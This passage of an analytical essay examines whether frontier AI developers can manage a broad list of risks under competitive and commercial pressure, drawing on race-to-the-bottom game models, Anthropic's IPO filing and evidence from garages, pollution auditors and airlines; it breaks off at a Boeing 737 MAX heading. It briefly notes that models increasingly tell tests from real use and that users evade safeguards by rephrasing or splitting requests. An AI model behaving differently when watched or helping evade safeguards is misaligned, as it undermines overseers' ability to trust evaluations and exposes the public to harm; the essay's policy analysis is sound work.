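# Whether frontier AI developers can manage a broad list of risks under competitive and commercial pressure

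## The risks, the companies and the pressures on them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX compete with them, as do Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their models write text and software, answer questions on almost any subject, and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help a scammer find victims or a novice work towards a biological weapon. The developers handle some of these risks under their own policies, and a few governments have begun to turn parts of that practice into law. The developers are managing these risks while competing with one another and spending sums they can recover only by selling more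 AI.

### How long the list is

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science, after their 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers four risks: scams, blackmail and sexual imagery produced with AI; manipulation of people's beliefs; cyberattacks; and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover two: unreliability (invented facts, faulty code, misleading advice) and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks, which come from wide use across society, cover another two: disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make informed choices for themselves.

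The list is short, at eight risks, because Bengio and colleagues covered only "emerging" risks, those that arise at the frontier of capability. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The new edition leaves these to other assessments, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel, but a company with customers and regulators cannot leave them to others.

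*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) provides a much longer list. Researchers from Virtue AI, Stanford University and eight other institutions read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line and recorded each risk they named. The company documents were usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with a developer's products. The researchers identified 314 risk categories, which they grouped into 45, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. The 314 categories are narrow. For example, OpenAI's policy restricted tailored legal, medical and financial advice that no professional had reviewed, while Google's rules for its Gemma models also mentioned accounting and government services, so the researchers added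 two more categories.

The figure of 314 counts things that policies mention, which are not all separate dangers that each need a team. A few are hardly dangers at all. Chinese policies, for example, forbid "subverting state power", and *AIR 2024* describes the enforcement of such rules as censorship. The count may also be too low, because the paper left out safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain how they will deal with severe risks from their most capable models. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70 percent of the 45 middle-level categories, but *AIR 2024* explicitly warns that coverage does not measure what a company does about a risk. Companies also change their lists. OpenAI's usage policy covered security and operational risks in detail in 2023 but touched on system security only briefly in 2024.

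Anthropic gave investors another list of risks in October 2026, when it registered to sell shares to the public and had to disclose what might hurt its shareholders. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They range from the loss of key staff to models that act harmfully on their own. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that the law should require outside testing of frontier models, he named only four areas, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A developer that handled all four well would have dealt with only three of Bengio and colleagues'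 eight risks, leaving fraud, bad medical advice and lost jobs unaddressed.

### What managing a risk takes

Managing a risk means reducing its likelihood or severity to a level that someone has decided is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the stages of this process from international standards used in other industries. A company first decides what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies how harm could occur, analyses how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the results with the level it set, and reduces any risk that exceeds it. The company monitors and reports throughout.

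A developer's risk management can be judged on five tasks: identifying a risk, assessing it, reducing it, monitoring it, and letting someone outside check. Each is harder with frontier models than with a product such as a medical device. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably in training, so a developer may not know what to look for. Assessment depends on tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result may describe only how the model behaves when tested. Safeguards reduce misuse, but users still get round some of them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. A developer can monitor customers who use a model through its own service, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them for anyone to download. Developers also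 have commercial reasons to keep the information needed for outside checks to themselves, though they sometimes share it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, review internal data and interview staff about how fast the company's development was going.

Ziosi and colleagues deliberately do not count transferring or accepting a risk as reducing it. Insurance, the usual way of transferring a risk, pays for the damage from a catastrophe but does not prevent it. Anthropic says in its filing, which CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

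Existing practice is rough by the standards of nuclear power. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) compared the companies' early frameworks to a "minimum viable product", a first version that a company tries out and then corrects. He thought this defensible because rigorous methods might take decades to mature, and AI models would keep advancing in the meantime. He advised critics to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. That is a fair test of a first draft, but it gives developers credit for revising their frameworks regardless of the direction of the changes.

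### Rivals and revenue

Frontier AI developers manage risks under competitive pressure from rivals that might ship first, and under commercial pressure from the need for revenue and the expectations of investors and customers. A monopolist would face only commercial pressure, and a laboratory with a rich patron and strong rivals would face mainly competitive pressure. Most frontier developers face both, in different proportions.

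Leading AI developers are only months ahead of their rivals. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press article carried by WPXI. He was explaining why a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gap look narrow, but other evidence also suggests that it is. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, and adds that none of the paid products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. Anthropic warns investors of the consequence in its filing: its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors"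 that do without them.

Commercial pressure is easiest to see at Anthropic, because a company that lists its shares must publish its accounts. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but it made an operating loss of $8 billion, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported from a leaked draft. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Third-quarter revenue was 47 percent higher than in the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of October, annualized sales were $81 billion.

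Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity total nearly $900 billion. Some of these can still be cancelled or are only planned, but Yeni Şafak puts the firm part at at least $417 billion, close to 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. The computing bills are largely fixed, while customers pay mostly by use and can leave. Two customers, neither under a long-term contract, brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Meta, one of the largest customers and itself an AI developer, has been looking for ways to buy less.

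Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company sold the shares at $83 and that they closed that day at $97.17. At the closing price, the shares outstanding were worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI remains private and may list in 2027. In October, a Reuters source cited by The Paypers said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, but no public accounts confirm those figures. Google and Meta also have income from advertising, so a slow quarter in AI should trouble them less.

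Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, a figure that connects the competitive and commercial pressures. A six-month delay would not necessarily cost the company 80 percent of its revenue, since many customers would keep using the older model. But they would stay only until a rival offered something better, and rivals are a few months away.

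There are reasons not to overstate these pressures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Anthropic held over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. It also reports that a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can sell but cannot overrule them. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that the index provider MSCI added the stock to its indexes the same day, so index funds had to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors think about safety, though it gives no sign that they punished the delay.

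Competition can also push towards caution. Amodei says that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down become interested in the practice when the recruits tell them about it. He also claims that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts the recruiting effect but only part of the second claim, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage, but not always.

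### Where a risk can end up

A risk from a frontier model ends up in one of four places. The first is a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, the policy covers loss of human control among other severe risks and calls for stronger safeguards as models become more powerful. A risk covered by such a framework can, at least on paper, delay a model.

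Fraud is a matter of ordinary product safety. The developer forbids it in the usage policy and relies on automatic filters and monitoring to catch customers who try it anyway. Much of this work happens after release. Anthropic concedes in its filing that people may circumvent these safeguards or accidentally switch them off, and that the safeguards may become outdated, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

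Courts decide copyright questions, and Anthropic lists disputes over how developers train their models among its business risks. Judges usually rule after the training has taken place, so the developer learns afterwards what it was allowed to do and what it owes.

Economic disruption is the risk that comes closest to being nobody's responsibility. In its IPO filing, Anthropic commits to "studying" it, with an index of how people use Claude, economic models and $200 million for work with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Under the definition above, these measures identify and assess the risk but do not reduce it. A usage policy can hardly forbid a customer to employ fewer clerks, and a clerk who loses her job because her employer bought an AI product has no obvious claim against the developer. Governments could take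 responsibility for the risk, and Anthropic has published proposals for them to do so, but the proposals are not binding.

Some risks are handled in more than one of these places, and a risk can move from one to another. More than ten of the thirteen sets of company policies in *AIR 2024* mentioned cyberattacks, which safety frameworks also cover. Chatbots' effects on their users' minds are a matter of product safety, and they also become a matter for the courts when a family sues. Anthropic tells investors that such effects "are not yet fully understood" and that the risks to minors may be particularly acute, according to passages quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Amodei's June proposal would take the final decision on four severe risks away from the company by allowing a government agency to block a model.

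### The whole list at once

A developer with enough people and time could probably manage many of these risks individually. It is less clear whether it can keep the whole list at an acceptable level at once, with rivals a few months away and a need for revenue. Work on each risk draws on the same engineers, computers and weeks before a release. Scripps News reported that Anthropic used its training delay to move technical staff from other work to safety, security and alignment (making a model's behaviour accord with human values). The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, which would be seventeen for each category in *AIR 2024* if all of them worked on managing risks.

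Managing many risks is less difficult than adding them up one by one suggests, because one safeguard can address several. A filter that screens requests can look for both malware and fraud, and a team that watches for stolen accounts helps with both. But a better filter does nothing about copyright or unemployment, so developers have to triage, choosing which risks to work on and which to leave. A developer that left only trivial risks alone could hardly be faulted. Triage becomes a problem if developers rank risks by how much they would cost the company or delay its next model, and give less weight to the harm to everyone else. The questions are which risks developers leave, what decides the choice, and whether a written policy, or someone with the power to enforce it, changes the result.

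## What economic models say about competition and safety

Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of how companies trade safety against speed. These models cannot show how careful a particular company is, but their assumptions are explicit, so readers can see which ones a conclusion depends on. Most of the models cover a single risk. Explaining which of many risks a company neglects requires two more ideas, one about who bears the harm and one about work that is hard to measure.

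### A race with one risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster.

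Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the rival (Armstrong and colleagues call this "enmity"). A team with no hostility is as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, while a team with a hostility of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Winning would then be worth about s − d to the second team, because that is the chance that its own AI succeeds. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It has no reason to overtake as long as

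s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the hostility between teams (d/e), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and disaster follows four times out of five. With a hostility of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The second team would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by cutting.

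The hostility in this derivation comes from the second team. However careful its founders are, a leader that intends to win can be only as safe as the size of its lead and the second team's attitude allow.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, a range twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

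| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. Each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the range of capabilities, e is the hostility between teams, and n is the number of teams. Below that maximum, doubling either the number of teams or the hostility halves the safety level.

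Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. When teams know every team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong. Adding teams raises the risk except when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case, extra teams slightly reduce the risk, because the winner among many teams is even less likely to be weak.

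Frontier developers can test one another's released models, so the full-information case fits their situation best. In that case, leads of a few months would mean low safety, but we can't say how low because there is no way to convert months into the economic model's units.

The modeled race also has a single finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. It adds that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the pioneers' research and wait for the rules to settle. If being first brings little advantage, a company has less to gain from neglecting safety. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that a lead is valuable but short-lived, which fits a perpetual race better than one with a single finish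 line.

### Rivals that can respond

Newer models let companies adjust their behavior over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines Amodei's call in September 2026 for developers to slow down while safety research catches up. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Faster safety progress, a greater danger of disaster and more patience all make it easier for the firms to settle on a slower pace. But racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by slowing down on its own, even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

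In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a danger that is high relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

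Information therefore helps in these models, although it does harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because teams in that model choose only once. Such a team can use its knowledge of a close rival only to decide how far to cut its precautions. A firm that chooses repeatedly can hold back for as long as its rival does, provided it can see what the rival is doing. For frontier developers, published test results therefore do both harm and good, because they show a leader how close the next company is but also give each company some evidence of whether the others have slowed down.

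### Several risks and one budget

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the incentive to race into the firm's impatience for profits, the harm that falls on other people, and the contest with rivals. Removing the rivals would eliminate only the contest. A monopolist would still have too little reason to prevent a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

The same reasoning applies to choosing among risks. A company that cares only about money pays for a safeguard if it saves the company more than it costs. The saving is the reduction in expected harm (probability times size) multiplied by the share of the harm that the company bears through damages, fines, lost customers or lost staff.

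In an example with invented figures, a company faces two risks. Risk A has an expected harm of $100 million, of which the company bears 50 percent. Risk B has an expected harm a hundred times larger, $10 billion, but the company bears only 0.2 percent of it, mainly because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and many victims could not successfully sue. Halving either risk costs $22 million. Halving A prevents $50 million of expected harm and saves the company $25 million, so the company pays for it. Halving B prevents $5 billion of expected harm but saves the company only $10 million, so the company does not pay for it.

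The safeguard against B would have a value to society of more than 200 times its cost. The company would pay for it if it bore more than 0.44 percent of the harm, so in a case like this, a small change in liability could change the company's decision.

Competition affects the rule by raising the cost of a safeguard. If the safeguard against A also delayed a release, and the company lost $5 million in sales to a rival as a result, the total cost would be $27 million and the company would drop A as well. A company with no close rival would lose less by waiting. Close rivals can therefore shorten the list of risks that a company manages, starting with those where the saving only just covers the cost.

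The company would still build some safeguards against B. If a $30 million filter halved both risks, it would save the company $35 million, and B would shrink as a by-product of the work on A. The company would also build a separate safeguard for B if customers valued it enough to bring in more than $12 million of extra profit. A large risk is most likely to go unmanaged when it needs its own safeguard and no customer will pay for one.

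The rule assumes that companies care only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption in much of their analysis and call it a kind of worst case, because the other motives of the people who run and staff AI companies usually favour caution. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. Founders who care about B for its own sake may pay the $22 million anyway, but they still have to find the money, and under the rule they will get little of it back.

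It also assumes that the company knows the expected harm. Askell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the safety of complex AI systems well, and note that an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety. This problem is probably worse for rare catastrophes than for everyday harms, because a company can count complaints and settlements but has no record of past disasters.

### Work that is hard to measure

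Even a company that wants to reduce both risks has to get its staff to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

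If two tasks compete for the same hours and are equally tiring, a worker who earns a bonus for only one will spend every hour on that one. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worthless without it, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker does not mind an uncertain income. They used this result to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely reward finishing on time. The builder might hurry and neglect details that the owner cannot easily check.

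A frontier developer can measure revenue, release dates and scores on capability tests, but it cannot measure how many attacks it prevented. If it ties promotions and bonuses to what it can measure, the theory predicts that employees will shift effort away from preventing rare disasters, even if nobody decides to neglect that work. The same shift can happen within safety work. A team can report the percentage of harmful requests that its filter blocked, but it will struggle to show that it has made loss of control less likely, so pay linked to reported results would favour work on the filter.

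Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several remedies. An employer can weaken the bonus for the measured task. It can give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, so that the two kinds of task don't compete for one person's time. It can also restrict what workers may do, since a constraint can replace a reward when performance is hard to judge. A separate safety team follows the second remedy. A rule that blocks a release until certain safeguards are in place resembles the third, because it removes the reward for shipping early.

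The drift of effort toward measured tasks depends on the tasks being substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both. For example, a developer that rewards its engineers for reliable code may also get code that is harder to attack. The drift also depends on how much people do without extra pay. The worker in the model willingly does some work for a fixed wage, and researchers who joined a company because they fear loss of control over AI may do a great deal.

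### When caution is rational

The race model makes careless behaviour look almost inevitable, but other assumptions give a better result. Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, consider two companies that each either cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. A company receives a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect. If it thinks that the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is rational when

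p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five conditions favour cooperation: trust that the other company will cooperate, a large gain from mutual caution, a small loss from being cautious alone, a small gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and a bad outcome if neither company is careful. Customers, regulators and courts can change these conditions. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early.

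*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives numbers for a game of this kind. Each of two teams either always plays safe or never does, and an unsafe team risks losing everything it has earned. The table shows the resulting payoffs at four levels of that risk.

| Risk of losing everything | Both safe (a) | Safe alone (b) | Unsafe alone (c) | Both unsafe (d) | What a team should do |
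|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Race, and prefer a race to mutual caution |
| 30% | 59 | 5.4 | 85.1 | 47.6 | Race, though mutual caution would be better for both |
| 70% | 59 | 5.4 | 36.5 | 20.4 | Play safe if the other probably will |
| 95% | 59 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Play safe whatever the other does |

Only the 30 percent row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each team does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. With these payoffs, the dilemma covers risks from about 13 to 51 percent. From about 51 to 92 percent, a team's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to play safe. At a risk of 70 percent, it should play safe if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that the other will. The exact percentages are specific to this game and don't measure the real danger from AI. The order of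 the rows is more informative, because it shows caution going from irrational to rational as the danger to the careless team grows.

In this game, a risk endangers only the team that takes it. If a catastrophe could also hurt careful companies, everyone would gain more from mutual caution, but a company would have less reason to be careful alone, since it might suffer anyway.

Companies that want mutual caution may still hesitate to arrange it because of antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways they could cooperate, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents to one another and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreed pause might do that. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case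 can deter cooperation even if the companies would win, and he proposes legal exemptions and official guidance. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Karnofsky rejects this whole picture in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He says too many of the companies do not want to slow down at all. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may accept them for the chance of enormous success. He expects that if Anthropic paused, such rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who want to work at the frontier.

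Askell and colleagues call a situation a collective action problem only if both companies prefer mutual caution to mutual carelessness. Karnofsky denies that this condition holds. The rivals he describes behave as if they were in the 10 percent row of the table. A more worried company that believes it is in the 70 percent row would play safe against a rival who shared its view. Against a rival that is certain to race, it gets 5.4 from caution and 20.4 from racing, so it races too. Two companies that disagree about the danger can therefore end up racing even if one of them would stop if the other did.

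The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the dilemma may once have been real, when the field consisted of a few companies whose leaders were worried about AI. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought that even then, progress would have slowed only moderately if the worried people had withdrawn. Wiblin also objected that today's leaders may be more worried in private than in public. Karnofsky said this did not match what he had heard from people in the industry, and that he would be astonished if it were true of Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. This is the weakest part of his case, because outsiders cannot check private conversations.

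He also has a large stake in the answer. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and his conclusion supports the company's decision to compete. At the time, he was helping to plan the next version of Anthropic's safety framework, which the company rewrote in 2026.

Even if no rival would follow a pause, that alone does not show that Anthropic should stay in the race, because each company that stays speeds up the whole field. Karnofsky accepts this and says he would like AI progress to be slower, other things being equal. He still thinks it would be a mistake for people worried about AI risk to leave, because a company at the frontier can develop safeguards, test dangerous models and inform the public in ways that others cannot. Someone who thought those benefits were small could accept everything he says about rivals and still want Anthropic to stop.

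If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they should welcome a rule that binds them all, and might write one themselves. If Karnofsky is right, some of them will resist it. He still thinks that only government policy can reduce the risk to a low level, since everyone would then have to follow the same rules. Askell and colleagues write that if caution benefits the companies as a group but leaves one of them worse off, the others could in principle compensate it.

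### Competing on safety

Competition may also produce a "race to the top", in which companies try to be safer than their rivals. In one version, customers who can tell which product is safer, and who care, pay more for it or refuse the alternative. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system. Buyers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A business will notice if a model invents facts in its reports, but it gains nothing directly when the same model refuses to help somebody else make a weapon. Customers therefore mostly strengthen the incentive to manage risks of type A.

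Karnofsky's version relies on imitation as well as the recruiting advantage that Amodei claims for responsible companies. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that a company can invent safeguards cheap enough for its rivals to copy. He compares this to animal welfare campaigns in which activists persuaded food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Those campaigns worked because the change cost the companies little. Some methods that frontier developers invented in the name of safety, such as training models on human feedback, have spread through the industry. But Karnofsky acknowledges that critics see these methods as commercial improvements that rivals would have copied anyway because they make models more useful.

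Competition for recruits is less likely to encourage safeguards that would make a company fall behind. Karnofsky says that responsible companies attract recruits, but also that a company that paused would lose recruits to its rivals. Both can be true if the people these companies want to hire care about responsibility but also want to work at the frontier. Such recruits would favor a company that adopted safeguards while staying competitive, but would start to leave if it accepted a delay long enough to lose its place at the frontier.

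## Evidence from other industries and from experiments

Every frontier developer has close rivals, so nobody can compare one that faces competition with one that doesn't. When a company drops a safeguard, it is therefore hard to tell whether it would have done so without competition. Researchers in other industries have had better evidence. Some compared garages that had a competitor on the same block with garages that had none, and others persuaded a regulator to randomly assign factories to one of two inspection systems.

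### Garages that compete for customers

Many American states require emissions tests for cars, and most of them leave the testing to private garages, dealers and petrol stations. Drivers choose the garage, and they want their cars to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 of these businesses in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers by being lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test.

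A mechanic can easily cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test. The computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete until the car has covered enough miles. New York passed cars built before 2001 with up to two incomplete checks but allowed newer cars only one, so the trick worked better on older cars.

Bennett and colleagues counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each garage and controlled for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. The table shows how much one more competitor changed the pass rate.

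| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars built before 2001 | +0.25 points |
| Cars built in 2001 or later | About zero |
| Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages | About zero |
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |

Only 7 percent of cars failed, so an increase of 0.09 points in the pass rate means that each extra competitor let through roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

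Neighbourhoods with many garages differ from those with few in many ways besides competition. For example, mechanics who work near each other might learn tricks from one another. But competition made a difference only for cars whose tests were easy to cheat on and for customers who were likely to leave. It had no such effect at 442 sites, run by organisations such as police departments and utilities, that tested only their own vehicles. Bennett and colleagues still do not claim to have proved causation, because garages choose where to open.

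They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a competitor within 0.2 miles. That is a small part of the problem, since earlier studies they cite, of an older type of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of failing cars. Either most cheating has other causes, or garages also respond to competitors more than 0.2 miles away. Enforcement did not stop the cheating, although state officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover, and 66 businesses lost their licences.

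Competition need not have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if new entrants push firms into separate niches, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Erasing a fault code probably provokes little emotional reaction, because it does slight harm to strangers the mechanic will never meet.

### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

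Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories since 1996 to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

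Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories over two years. They moved about half of the factories, chosen at random, to a system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
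- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more than those whose readings did not.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory was within the legal limit in 29 percent of readings, and many of the false figures sat just below the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The factories then cut their actual pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories normally differ). The dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, cut the most.

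Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also caution that the result may not hold in other sectors. Still, the trial shows that the old rules achieved little while factories chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

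### Airlines short of money

Commercial pressure can also weaken safety by leaving a company with less to spend on it. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the operating margins of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accidents in the following year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to exist just because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

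Small airlines seemed to account for most of the link, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, may supervise them more closely.

Later studies complicate the result. In data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a Brigham Young University announcement. If so, the danger is greatest when a company is close to its target, perhaps because a small saving could then be enough to reach it. Madsen does not think managers consciously trade safety for savings. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, linked accidents and incidents at US airlines to fuel prices, interest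 rates and other economic conditions, and concluded that these probably affect safety through managers' decisions.

These studies measure financial pressure, which can come from rivals but also from expensive fuel or bad management. A more direct test of competition's effect came in 1978, when the United States stopped controlling fares and routes and new airlines entered the market. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards, and the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year over the whole period she studied.

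### The Boeing 737 MAX

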